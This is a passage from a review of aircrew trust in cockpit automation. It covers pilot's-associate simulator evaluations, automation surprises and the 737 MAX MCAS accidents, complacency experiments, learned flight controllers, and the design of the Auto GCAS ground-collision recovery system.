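Pilots filled in questionnaires after the last full mission in each version, marking any point on a scale from 1 to 5. The team had decided beforehand that an average of 3.5 would count as satisfactory. The four display functions were page selection, symbol selection, window placement, and panning and zooming, and three of them reached that average. Pilots generally rated the functions between "of use" (3) and "of considerable use" (4). On average, they overrode or corrected them between "seldom" and "now and then", and symbol selection needed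 correcting least.

| What the pilots rated | Average | Meaning on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The associate switched to actions on contact when it should have | 4.15 | Slightly above "frequently" |
| It switched when the crew meant to fly on past the threat | 2.40 | Between "seldom" and "now and then" |
| Usefulness of the mission button | 4.4 | Between "considerable" and "extreme" |
| Usefulness of the pilot's task button | 4.3 | The same |
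| Usefulness of the copilot's task button | 4.3 | The same |
| Usefulness of the associate's task button | 4.0 | "Of considerable use" |

Pilots liked the buttons, though some complained that they hadn't had enough training with them. They also rated the manager overall as almost always predictable and said it "frequently" gave the right information at the right time.

The two ratings for intent estimation are based on pilots' recollections, not measured rates, and they don't show what caused the false switches. By design, an unexpected detection directly activated the actions on contact task, whatever the crew intended. A crew trying to slip past the enemy could therefore get the contact displays because of this fixed rule, even if the system hadn't misread the crew's behaviour. Miller's planned fixes included better ways to block the task during a deliberate attack, when the crew expects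 to meet the enemy. They also included finer control of the map and more predictable window positions, despite the system's good rating for predictability.

Pilots rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard six-part questionnaire. The overall average was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a reduction of about a fifth. Mental demand fell, as did three of the other five parts.

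| Part of the index | Without the associate | With the associate | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 54.5 | 40.3 | Yes |
| Time pressure | 62.1 | 45.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 62.6 | 48.5 | Yes |
| Frustration | 52.8 | 45.6 | Marginal |
| Own performance | 35.0 | 42.1 | No |

The last row seems to conflict with the other questionnaire. On the workload index's usual scoring, a higher number means worse performance, which would put the associate slightly behind, although the difference could easily be due to chance. On the other questionnaire, pilots rated their effectiveness more than half a point higher out of five with the associate, averaged over four kinds of mission. Miller suggests that on the workload index pilots judged their performance against what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had, so a better cockpit would have raised their standards.

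The workload result is the strongest in the study, but the statistical test treated the eight pilots as separate cases. The two members of a crew shared every mission, and a bad mission would have raised both their workload scores, so the effective sample is closer to four crews. The pilots also knew when they had the associate, and they rated it for the company that built it, in that company's simulator.

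Another simulation in the same Army programme suggests that the equipment matters as well as the software. In *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*, Heers and Casper (1998) compared the advanced equipment, which had longer-range sensors, with a more basic set. Four crews reported lower workload and better situational awareness with the advanced equipment. The associate's 11 points were therefore a gain over an already improved cockpit. Pilots' ratings of awareness were also related to their ratings on three parts of the workload index, which is a reason not to treat several favourable ratings from the same pilots as independent evidence.

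### Did predictability make the mistakes tolerable?

Pilots rated the associate highly despite false switches and occasional corrections. Miller thinks its predictability, together with the four buttons, may have made them willing to tolerate its mistakes. This is plausible, and if he is right, designers could field an associate with imperfect intent estimation as long as its behaviour is easy to anticipate.

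An associate can be predictable even if it sometimes misreads the crew, because the pilot can know what it will do for each task it infers without knowing when it will infer the wrong one. A pilot who knows that the associate brings up the sensor page and a closer map for actions on contact will recognise a false switch at once and know what to correct. An equally accurate associate that chose its pages in some obscure way would leave the pilot wondering whether it had made a mistake.

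The simulation could not test this, because every crew flew with the same version of the associate, and eight pilots are too few to compare those who found it predictable with those who did not. The results also have other possible explanations. The mistakes did little harm, since a wrong page wastes a few seconds and the associate was not firing weapons, and the benefits may have outweighed them. Pilots who liked the system in general may also have rated it highly for both predictability and usefulness.

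In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied predictability and accuracy separately. They asked 23 people to find and click buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. The normal menus stayed in place, and an extra toolbar offered eight buttons that the user might want next. In the predictable version, the toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons. In the other version, its contents changed at random. The researchers fixed the sequence so that the toolbar held the right button either 50% or 70% of the time.

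Predictability made people feel more in control, raising their average rating on a 7-point scale from 3.73 with the random toolbar to 4.73 with the predictable one. They also had a better idea of when the toolbar would contain what they needed. Accuracy increased the feeling of control too, and only accuracy made people faster or made them use the toolbar more. When the right button was there, people took it from the toolbar 71% of the time in the less accurate version and 86% in the more accurate one. Predictability made almost no difference to this rate (79% with the random toolbar and 78% with the predictable one). People found a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time more useful and less frustrating than a predictable one that was right 50% of the time.

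The frustration ratings come closest to testing Miller's idea. When the toolbar was wrong half the time, average frustration was 4.23 with the random version and 3.50 with the predictable one. When it was wrong 30% of the time, the figures were 2.55 and 2.73. Predictability might make frequent mistakes less frustrating, but the overall difference between the two versions was not statistically reliable, so this is only a hint. Gajos and colleagues conclude that a gain in accuracy or predictability cannot fully make up for a loss in the other.

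These results should not be applied directly to a cockpit. A wrong guess delayed the office users by a fraction of a second and left the familiar menus in place, but in a helicopter it may hide a symbol the crew needs. The random toolbar was also a deliberate worst case that no engineer would install in an aircraft. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, describe evaluations of such adaptive displays as having mixed results in general.

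In the office study, the researchers tracked the eyes of 16 participants in some extra sessions. People looked at the toolbar and failed to find the button in 41% of cases with the random version and 34% with the predictable one. The sample was small, but the result suggests that predictability helps people know when a system is worth consulting, which may matter more to pilots than frustration does. Calibrated trust depends partly on knowing this, and a satisfaction questionnaire could easily miss the effect.

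A proper test in the helicopter simulator would need two versions of the associate that made the same number of mistakes. One would always show the same pages in the same places for a given task, while the other would optimise the layout afresh each time. If Miller is right, crews with the first version should recover faster from a false switch and keep the associate on longer afterwards.

### From the simulator to the Apache

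Miller wrote before the team had finished analysing its performance data, and promised a later paper on them. Benes and Robertson's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation* covered the simulation for a helicopter engineers' conference, and Robertson's *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System* covered the flights at the next one. Those two papers are the place to look for objective results. The company's announcements and the trade press mostly give dates, numbers of flights and plans.

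The flights began later than expected. Miller had expected the demonstration phase to start in July 1998, but the associate first flew in an Apache Longbow that October. Boeing then planned full demonstration flights for January and February 1999, but didn't unveil the system until that July at Yuma, where reporters and officials came to fly in the prototype (Boeing, 1999). Boeing counted more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August, and stressed that the pilot could accept or reject any action the associate suggested.

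These flights show that the software could run in a real helicopter, with real vibration and sensors. They provide little evidence of how well crews would tolerate its mistakes, because visitors on demonstration flights had not had 25 hours of training and did not have to fight a battle. Boeing also did not explain what made a sortie successful.

The people buying the helicopters still seemed satisfied, though their acceptance is different from that of the pilots who fly them. According to Aviation Week's *Apache Tests Power*, the Army and Boeing believed the associate was ready to move to operational aircraft. Lopez reported in Flight International that the Army planned to put it in Apaches rebuilt under a third multi-year contract, with installation in a batch of 218 to begin in 2007. Lieutenant Colonel George Dimitrov, the Army's programme manager, told him that the Apache office had embraced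 the system.

### When the associate also takes over tasks

The 1998 simulation did not include the choice of who does each task. Researchers at the armed forces university in Munich, where CASSY and CAMA had begun, later tried a version of that choice with military helicopter pilots in a simulator. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an associate for a two-pilot transport helicopter whose commander also directs several unmanned reconnaissance aircraft.

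Like the American system, it has a model of the crew's tasks and a mission plan. It infers what each pilot is doing from button presses, control movements, speech and gaze. Each task in the model has eight numbers that rate its demands on the pilot, such as looking at spatial information, listening to speech or moving the hands. The software combines the numbers for all current tasks and adds a penalty where two tasks compete for the same capacity. It then simulates the plan ahead to predict whether the load will become too high.

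The associate lets the crew work undisturbed for as long as possible and intervenes when it finds a neglected task, a coming peak in workload or a critical event such as a system failure. If the pilots have overlooked something but have the capacity to deal with it, the associate draws their attention to it. If they are too busy, it simplifies the situation, for example by offering a solution that they can accept with one button. It takes over a task only when the crew cannot handle it and the risk is high.

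In one mission, a heavily loaded helicopter was leaving a landing zone as enemy troops approached from the south. The pilot had to exceed the normal limit on continuous engine power and fly a route with a sharp turn. He was also studying the map to find his position and had not completed the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate classified this as a workload peak and completed the checklist itself. On a scale of 1 to 7, the pilot rated the associate's support and timing 6 each, but the clarity of its strategy 5.

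The ratings of 45 interventions showed a similar difference. Pilots found 87% useful and judged the type of help right for the situation in 93%, but clearly understood which type they were getting in only 78%.

The design may explain this. When a pilot forgets a checklist, the software may send a message on one flight and complete the checklist on another, depending on its estimate of his workload. To predict which it will do, the pilot would have to estimate his workload the same way the software does. In the American associate, the link between a task and its displays was easier to learn, although a workload estimate also influenced the result. The Munich associate uses synthetic speech to announce the tasks it takes over and lists them on a screen. Brand and Schulte want future versions to announce in advance how they will share the work.

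Brand and Schulte report that the associate saved the simulated helicopter from destruction several times, once by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. No comparison group flew without the associate, so we can't know how many of these errors the pilots would have caught themselves. Brand and Schulte acknowledge that the small number of pilots is another limit, and they chose an exploratory study for that reason.

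Künzel and Schulte (2023), in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, point out a further weakness of an associate that relies on a prepared plan. If the situation changes unexpectedly, the plan can become useless and the system can no longer help. They propose an associate that would infer the pilot's goal from the pilot's actions. Using a model of what is possible in the mission, it would look for the goal that makes those actions a sensible plan, allowing for uncertainty about the surroundings. This could cover situations for which nobody has written a template, but it could also lead the associate to conclusions that the crew had not been briefed to expect. As of 2023, Künzel and Schulte had not yet tried the idea with pilots.

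## Surprises and unnoticed failures

When the Army's helicopter associate wrongly switched to its contact displays, the crew saw the map zoom in and could correct the mistake with a button. Other automated systems give much less sign that they have changed what they are doing, and the pilots may find out only when the aircraft fails to turn, descend or slow down. Such an event is an automation surprise, in which the system does something the crew did not expect or fails to do what they expected. A system can also fail without the crew noticing, which may be worse for calibrated trust because the pilot gets no reason to trust the system less.

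### How a surprise develops

Most of the evidence comes from the airliner's flight management system, which flies the aircraft in modes. Each mode is a different rule for controlling height, speed or direction. One mode holds the rate of climb the pilot has set, and another follows a descent path the computer has calculated. The pilot chooses the mode, but the computer can also change it. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 sets a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the computer drops the chosen rate and switches to a different climb mode. The rate of climb can then change sharply without any further input from the pilot.

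Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how a crew's expectations of the automation can become wrong well before anyone is surprised. A pilot makes an entry with an unintended effect, or the computer changes mode by itself, and the crew continue with outdated expectations of what the system will do. They usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, so they may have little time left to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when a system acts without being instructed immediately beforehand, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

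A survey by Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, includes the experience of a crew that air traffic control had told to level off at 29,000 feet. Their computer still held the originally planned 31,000. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and by the time they had worked out why, its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent, and the aircraft dived at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the computer's calculated path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. The computer had followed its rules throughout, but the crew had forgotten to update the altitude, and nothing drew their attention to the mistake until the aircraft failed to descend.

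The survey went to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Pilots who had problems to report were probably more likely to reply, so this proportion may be too high, but their descriptions are still useful. Pilots gave 38 reports of trouble with the logic of the calculated climb and descent paths, and 28 of mode changes they had not commanded.

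The cockpit shows the current mode as a few abbreviated letters at the top of each pilot's main display. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* cites an eye-tracking study in which crews typically spent less than 5% of their time looking at them. In a simulator study, *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) found that poorly designed feedback delayed pilots in detecting disturbances to their flight path, which let the disturbances grow. The pilots completed the flight but rarely diagnosed the cause, because they were short of time and did not know enough about the system.

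### Gaps that normal flying hides

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a 737-300 training simulator on a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the type in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up an approach, but the pilots did much worse with unusual events.

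Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the throttle levers automatically, and below 64 knots it pushes them forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one did not know the purpose of that step. The pilots only described what they would do, and some said afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would think to hold them.

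During the approach, the experimenters cut the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The beam's pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display and the researchers did not time them precisely. Pilots can miss the disappearance of a symbol, especially when the aircraft is still doing roughly what it should.

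A pilot could fly hundreds of normal sectors without meeting either problem, so the trust built up on those flights is a poor guide to how the AI would perform in an abandoned take-off.

### How often pilots meet surprises

Later surveys suggest that surprises are common and usually harmless. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, questioned 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every hundred flights for the typical pilot in the sample, who flew 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into a state the crew did not want, and one damaged the aircraft. Surprises were more frequent among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

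The later Brazilian survey of 145 airline pilots covered a narrower event, mode confusion, in which the crew are mistaken about which mode the automation is in. The pilots reported about two cases a year each, mostly in the final stages of flight. They found the vertical navigation modes the most confusing, much as the 737-300 pilots had decades earlier.

In de Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), 106 of the 180 Dutch pilots who reported a surprise (59%) said the most recent one had not changed their trust, and only 17 reported a large drop. One reason may be that many of them soon understood what had happened. One pilot explained that entering a new approach while already flying one can make the aircraft turn back towards the start. The pilot knew why it did this but was still surprised for a moment. A surprise of that kind may even improve calibration, because the pilot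 learns a rule of the system and can expect it next time.

Of those who answered, 89% had noticed the surprise themselves, with no prompt from an alarm or the other pilot. But the survey could count only surprises that somebody had noticed, so it leaves out any mode changes that the whole crew missed.

### The function that pilots had not been told about

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, a later version of the same airliner. The MAX had larger engines, which changed its handling when the nose was high relative to the oncoming air. In manual flight with the flaps up, if a sensor indicated that this angle was too great, MCAS moved the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the tail.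 But it started again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still read high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

Boeing did not train pilots on MCAS. According to Flying, an aviation magazine, the company assumed that they would recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the tail keeps moving without a command. In its *Final Committee Report*, the US House Transportation Committee describes how Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and accuses the company of planning to play the function down. MCAS therefore met all of Woods and Sarter's conditions in an extreme form. It acted without an instruction, nothing in the cockpit identified it, and the pilots had no mental model of it.

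On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Denpasar to Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The nose kept pitching down. They eventually switched off the electric trim, moved the tail with a hand wheel and completed the flight. Indonesian investigators found that the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but attributed the nose-down movement to the speed trim system, an older function that the pilots knew about. He did not report that they had switched off the trim. The next morning the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with another crew. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to hold the nose up. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

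The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, took part in the inquiry and examined why the pilots had not reacted as expected. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traced the problem to how Boeing had tested its assumption about their reaction. Boeing had made the tail move by itself in a simulator and checked whether pilots could cope. It had not simulated a faulty sensor, which on the real aircraft also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. With all this happening at once, the crews did not immediately carry out the right procedure. The NTSB added that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The fault also did not look like a textbook runaway, because the tail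 stopped moving whenever the pilot used the switches.

The second accident shows that telling crews about a function may not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told crews to switch off the electric trim if the nose kept pitching down. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019. *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019) describes the barrage of alarms they faced. By then the tail was well out of position and the aircraft was flying fast, which made the trim wheel very hard to turn by hand. The electric trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

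MCAS was too narrow to count as an associate, but an associate with some authority over the controls could fail in the same way. A test that injects only the unwanted action would not reproduce the full difficulty, because in a real failure the crew would also have to deal with everything else the faulty sensor had affected, including the associate's own advice.

### Help that disappears unnoticed

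Because the Denpasar crew coped with the fault, the next crew got an aircraft whose most dangerous behaviour nobody had properly described. In a laboratory experiment for the 1994 workshop, Taylor, Shadrake and Haugh had studied a much milder case of people making up for a machine. The experiment looked at what happens when a computer that has been helping gives work back at a busy moment, contrary to the First Law of Adaptive Aiding.

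Twelve staff from the researchers' own centre, none of them aircrew, did three tasks at once on a screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick, corrected four gauges when they drifted, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. The computer could do part or all of the gauge and fuel tasks. Each person worked through four five-minute scenarios in which events came faster and faster.

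In two scenarios, the computer gave more help as the workload rose. In the other two, it did so at first, but shortly after the busiest period began, a warning appeared on the screen that one task was about to become fully automatic. The computer instead returned that task to manual control. The researchers had told all the participants that the computer's judgement was imperfect and that they might have to compensate.

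Only three of the 12 noticed that the promised help had not come. The rest took on the extra work without realising why they had it, and performance did not clearly drop in the uncooperative scenarios. Trust ratings averaged 4.23 on a scale of 1 to 7. Ratings of trust and of the automation's accuracy, dependability, reliability and predictability were slightly higher after the cooperative scenarios, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that extra work looked the same on the screen whether the situation or the computer's withdrawal caused it, and that people who felt confident and were coping would tend to blame themselves for any lapse.

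The experiment has several weaknesses. Performance on the fuel task was worst in a cooperative scenario that left it fully automatic, so the automation may have been worse at the task than the people, and giving it back may have helped them. The researchers also wondered whether the screen layout had made the warning easy to miss. Trust was middling from the start, so it had little room to fall, and 12 people are too few to reveal a modest change.

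Even so, the result undermines the common practice of judging an associate by pilots' reports and ratings. If pilots report no surprises after a trial, the associate may have worked well, or the pilots may have unknowingly done some of its work. Their ratings could be the same in both cases, and evaluators could distinguish the two only with a log of what the associate did and what it should have done. Taylor and his colleagues saw that people outside the team could be misled too, since a commander who sees only good results may credit the machine with what the crew achieved. They recommended that a computer check that the person is ready before giving a task back. They also doubted that a label showing the automation's status would be enough, and suggested pictures or a dialogue that would let pilots compare their expectations with the machine's plans.

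### Complacency

Taylor's participants missed a failure while they were busy and new to the system. Longer experience with automation that is usually right creates a different problem, because people stop checking it. *By the Book* (Bhana, 2010), a study of airline pilots, defines this automation complacency as no longer applying the appropriate supervision and monitoring, but does not specify how much monitoring is appropriate. As with the Tornado's radar, it is sensible, up to a point, to monitor a system less as it proves reliable.

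The best-known experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who used much the same tasks as Taylor's team. Participants did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while the computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The computer's reliability stayed constant for some people, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between high (correcting about 88% of faults) and low (about 56%). People with the alternating computer caught about 82% of its failures, and people with the constant one only about 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were the only task, people caught nearly all the failures in either condition.

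That last result helps explain complacency. The participants could see the failures, but with two other tasks to do, they gave less attention to the one that seemed to be running without trouble. The experiment also suggests that steady behaviour, which aircrew want and which makes an associate easy to predict, can lower their guard. The participants were volunteers at a desk, not pilots, and the failures were far more frequent than any aircraft system's would be. Rarer failures would probably be harder to catch, since people would have even less reason to look for them.

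Researchers disagree about how much complacency contributes to automation surprises. Complacency is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which people who get no contradictory feedback can become careless and shift their attention away from the automation. A single failure can then sharply reduce their trust. De Boer and Dekker compare this with a model in which surprise is the moment someone realises that what they see no longer fits their understanding of the situation. They argue that their Dutch survey supports the second model, because most pilots' trust did not fall, most had noticed the surprise themselves, and few blamed it on trusting the automation too much.

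De Boer and Dekker's evidence on blame is weaker than it looks. They report that pilots named excessive trust or complacency 38 times, which is 12% of the 315 causes named but about 21% of the 180 surprises. Many people are also reluctant to admit complacency, or unaware of it. The most common answer, in 63% of cases, was that the system had malfunctioned. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this as the pilots not understanding the system, since aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible, but it means their conclusion depends mainly on overruling what the pilots said.

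The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the problem is mainly inattention, training should keep pilots checking the system, perhaps by exposing them to failures. If the problem is mainly that the system is too complicated to follow, designers should simplify it and make its state easier to see. The experiment and the survey can both be right, because poor feedback is most harmful when the pilot is hardly looking. Adding alerts to an associate will not fix inattention on its own, because nuisance alerts teach pilots to ignore them.

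Complacency does not explain the airline pilots in Riley's experiments who kept using failed automation, because the game told them when it was failing.

### What learned controllers add

A learned controller is software trained to do its task, often over millions of simulated flights, instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Such controllers now fly aircraft with people aboard. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter through long-range combat manoeuvres. Centaur cued the pilot in the cockpit when to fire.

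Pilots can study the modes of a flight management system. The rules may be hard to remember, but they are written down, and an instructor can explain why the aircraft did not descend. A learned controller may have no written rules to study. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, and even its engineers may be unable to predict what it will do in a situation that was not in its training. Gaps in the pilot's understanding, one of Woods and Sarter's conditions for a surprise, then become partly unavoidable.

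A failure may also give no sign that anything has broken. When the 737's glideslope signal disappeared, a component had lost its input, and a designer could have added an alarm for that. A learned controller that meets an unfamiliar situation can keep producing smooth, confident commands while every sensor and computer works normally. Even very strong systems can have this kind of weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng and colleagues tried several ways of protecting Go programs that play better than any human against opponents trained to exploit them, but newly trained opponents still beat every defended program. Flying is a different problem, and nobody is searching for the controller's weaknesses in ordinary flight, but an enemy in combat would be.

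High average performance makes this harder to guard against. In *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025) apply the American researcher Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum" to airliners. The more reliable an automated system seems, the less attention its operator pays to it, and the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. In their survey of 220 pilots, 73% already believed that AI can make accurate and timely decisions. They propose an AI teammate that would monitor the other automated systems and keep the pilots informed with simple updates. This could help with a problem like the forgotten cruise altitude, where the data were available but nobody had put them together. But if the teammate became reliable enough, pilots would presumably stop checking its updates too.

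They give Honeywell's Anthem, a cockpit system that the manufacturer describes as using deterministic AI, as an example of such a teammate. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, which makes testing and accident investigation easier. Determinism helps the pilot less, because no two flights produce exactly the same input, and a small difference in the situation can still lead to a different action.

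Retraining a learned controller may improve its average performance but change how it behaves in situations pilots thought they knew. Sarter and Woods found a simple form of this problem in the 1990s, when one airline was running three slightly different versions of the 737-300's software. Pilots sent in 54 reports of the computer rejecting their entries, often because a format that worked in one aircraft did not work in the next. Those pilots saw an error message, whereas a pilot flying with a retrained controller might first notice a change when the aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly.

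## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. Unlike the learned controllers, it follows rules that engineers wrote, and it does only one job, so it isn't an associate. But it seems to breach both conditions that aircrew set at the Cambridge workshop, because it overrides the pilot and doesn't ask first. Researchers followed pilots' trust in it from flight testing into ordinary squadrons, making it the best-studied case of automation that takes the controls from a military pilot.

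### Thirty years of development

Controlled flight into terrain is a crash in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, fixated on a target, overloaded, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes.

A military study of 2005–06 found that the rate of ground collisions in fighter and attack aircraft had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain that the warnings often came when pilots saw no danger, so pilots turned them off. The warnings also worked only if the pilot was conscious, understood the alert and flew the right escape.

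Engineers began work on an automatic recovery system in 1984, using a research F-16 and a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. In the early 1990s they added a digital terrain map, so the software could account for terrain ahead of the aircraft. For years the work was a sideline to other test programmes. By 1996 the Air Force had no more money for it, and the team turned to foreign partners. Sweden joined, and the first programme devoted to the system flew in 1998. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the services to halve their accidents, and the 2005–06 study concluded that fighters could meet that target only with Auto GCAS. It entered service in late 2014.

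Attitudes probably contributed to the delay. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (2014), Koltai, Ho and colleagues reported that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. One version of this belief was that ground collisions weed out weak pilots. Combat equipment also tended to be funded before safety equipment, so supporters of Auto GCAS presented it as improving both combat capability and safety.

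### How the system recovers an aircraft

The system uses navigation equipment to locate the aircraft on a stored terrain map. It projects the aircraft's path over the map and compares it with the profile of the ground nearby. If the comparison shows that the aircraft will soon be unable to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

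Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that a pilot from an allied nation lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training flight on 5 May 2016, and that the system rolled the aircraft upright. *Automation saves another pilot*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives his account. He remembered starting a practice fight and seeing his instructor, then waking to the instructor shouting at him to recover. At first he thought he was in bed. He needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control.

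A warning could not have saved him because he was unconscious. His slow recovery also shows a weakness in handing back control as soon as the ground is no longer a threat. Comparing the flight path with the terrain does not show whether the pilot is awake, so a pilot who is still unconscious depends on the system being ready to act again.

The designers ranked three requirements. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then not impede the mission, and only then avoid collisions. One reason to put collision avoidance last is that pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and would probably leave it off much of the time if it kept interrupting attacks. With this ranking, the designers accepted some crashes they might have prevented in order to avoid interfering with pilots the rest of the time.

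### Why it waits until the last moment

A nuisance activation is an intervention or warning that the pilot judges unnecessary. To find out when an automatic recovery becomes a nuisance, test pilots flew at terrain in different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped researchers spot pilots who had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

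Earlier designers had measured the problem by height above the ground. In these flights, engineers measured it by the time remaining before the last instant at which the best recovery would just miss the ground. Pilots accepted an aggressive recovery, one that used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before that instant. The engineers called this interval the nuisance budget.

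The table shows what the budget means for a jet flying at 250 metres a second. The simple calculation assumes that the wings are already level, the speed stays constant and the aircraft reaches 5 g at once, so a real recovery needs more height.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it | Earliest acceptable height for an automatic recovery | Lowest height for a warning, with 2 seconds to react |
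|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 25 m | 65 m | 90 m | 110 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 190 m | 400 m | 460 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 325 m | 1,075 m | 1,185 m |

No single activation height would work for all three dives. A system that always took over at 400 metres would suit the 30° dive but act too late to prevent a crash in the 60° dive. In the 10° dive it would take over at more than four times the necessary height, so it would constantly interfere with a pilot flying at low level.

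The last column shows why a warning cannot replace an automatic recovery. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery, so a warning must sound at least 2 seconds before the last instant to pull up, which is half a second earlier than pilots want. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can avoid nuisance warnings, and that only an automatic recovery can meet the limit because it removes the pilot's reaction time. The argument has a gap, since the test pilots were judging when to start a pull-up, not when a warning should sound. A pilot might tolerate an early sound better than losing control to the system early, although pilots did turn off the older warnings.

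Triggering late reduces the safety margin. The 1.5 seconds must also cover every error in the system, including errors in the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the prediction of how quickly the aircraft will respond. In the 30° dive, if the map puts a ridge 100 metres lower than it really is, that error uses up 0.8 seconds and leaves 0.7 seconds for all the others. Starting 3 seconds early would double the margin, but the system would then take over at about 585 metres, far earlier than pilots would accept. The designers therefore had to rely on accurate maps and navigation for safety, rather than a larger margin.

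The 1.5-second figure came from test pilots who were deliberately flying at terrain. In combat, a pilot who has seen a ridge and plans to clear it narrowly might find even a 1.5-second trigger intrusive, while one who hasn't seen it would presumably welcome a much earlier trigger. The system cannot distinguish between them, so it activates late enough that the difference matters little.

### What test pilots and engineers thought

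Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots (14 men and one woman), aged 28 to 65. All had flown with the system, and their median experience of working on it was 2.5 years. The researchers surveyed them online, interviewed them, and watched tests and social gatherings to learn how test pilots think. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, analysed what appears to be the same group, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

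The rarity of false alarms did the most to raise trust. Pilots told the interviewers that the system did not act sooner than they would have. They had also seen it work repeatedly in tests, and they liked that the recovery matched how they were trained to pull up. Two arrowheads on the head-up display, called chevrons, helped them anticipate an activation. The chevrons move in from the sides as the danger grows and meet when the recovery starts. In Lee and See's terms, the test results are evidence about performance, while the familiar manoeuvre and the chevrons help the pilot understand the system's process.

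Most of the pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and some said this had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it. The pilots were also more inclined to believe in a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or an engineer did.

When asked to choose the highest level of automation they would accept on a ten-level scale, 65% of the test pilots chose the level at which the computer does the whole job and then always tells the human. That is much more automation than the Mission Management Aid's aircrew would allow for re-routing. However, the two groups were judging different tasks, and the test pilots had years of evidence about theirs.

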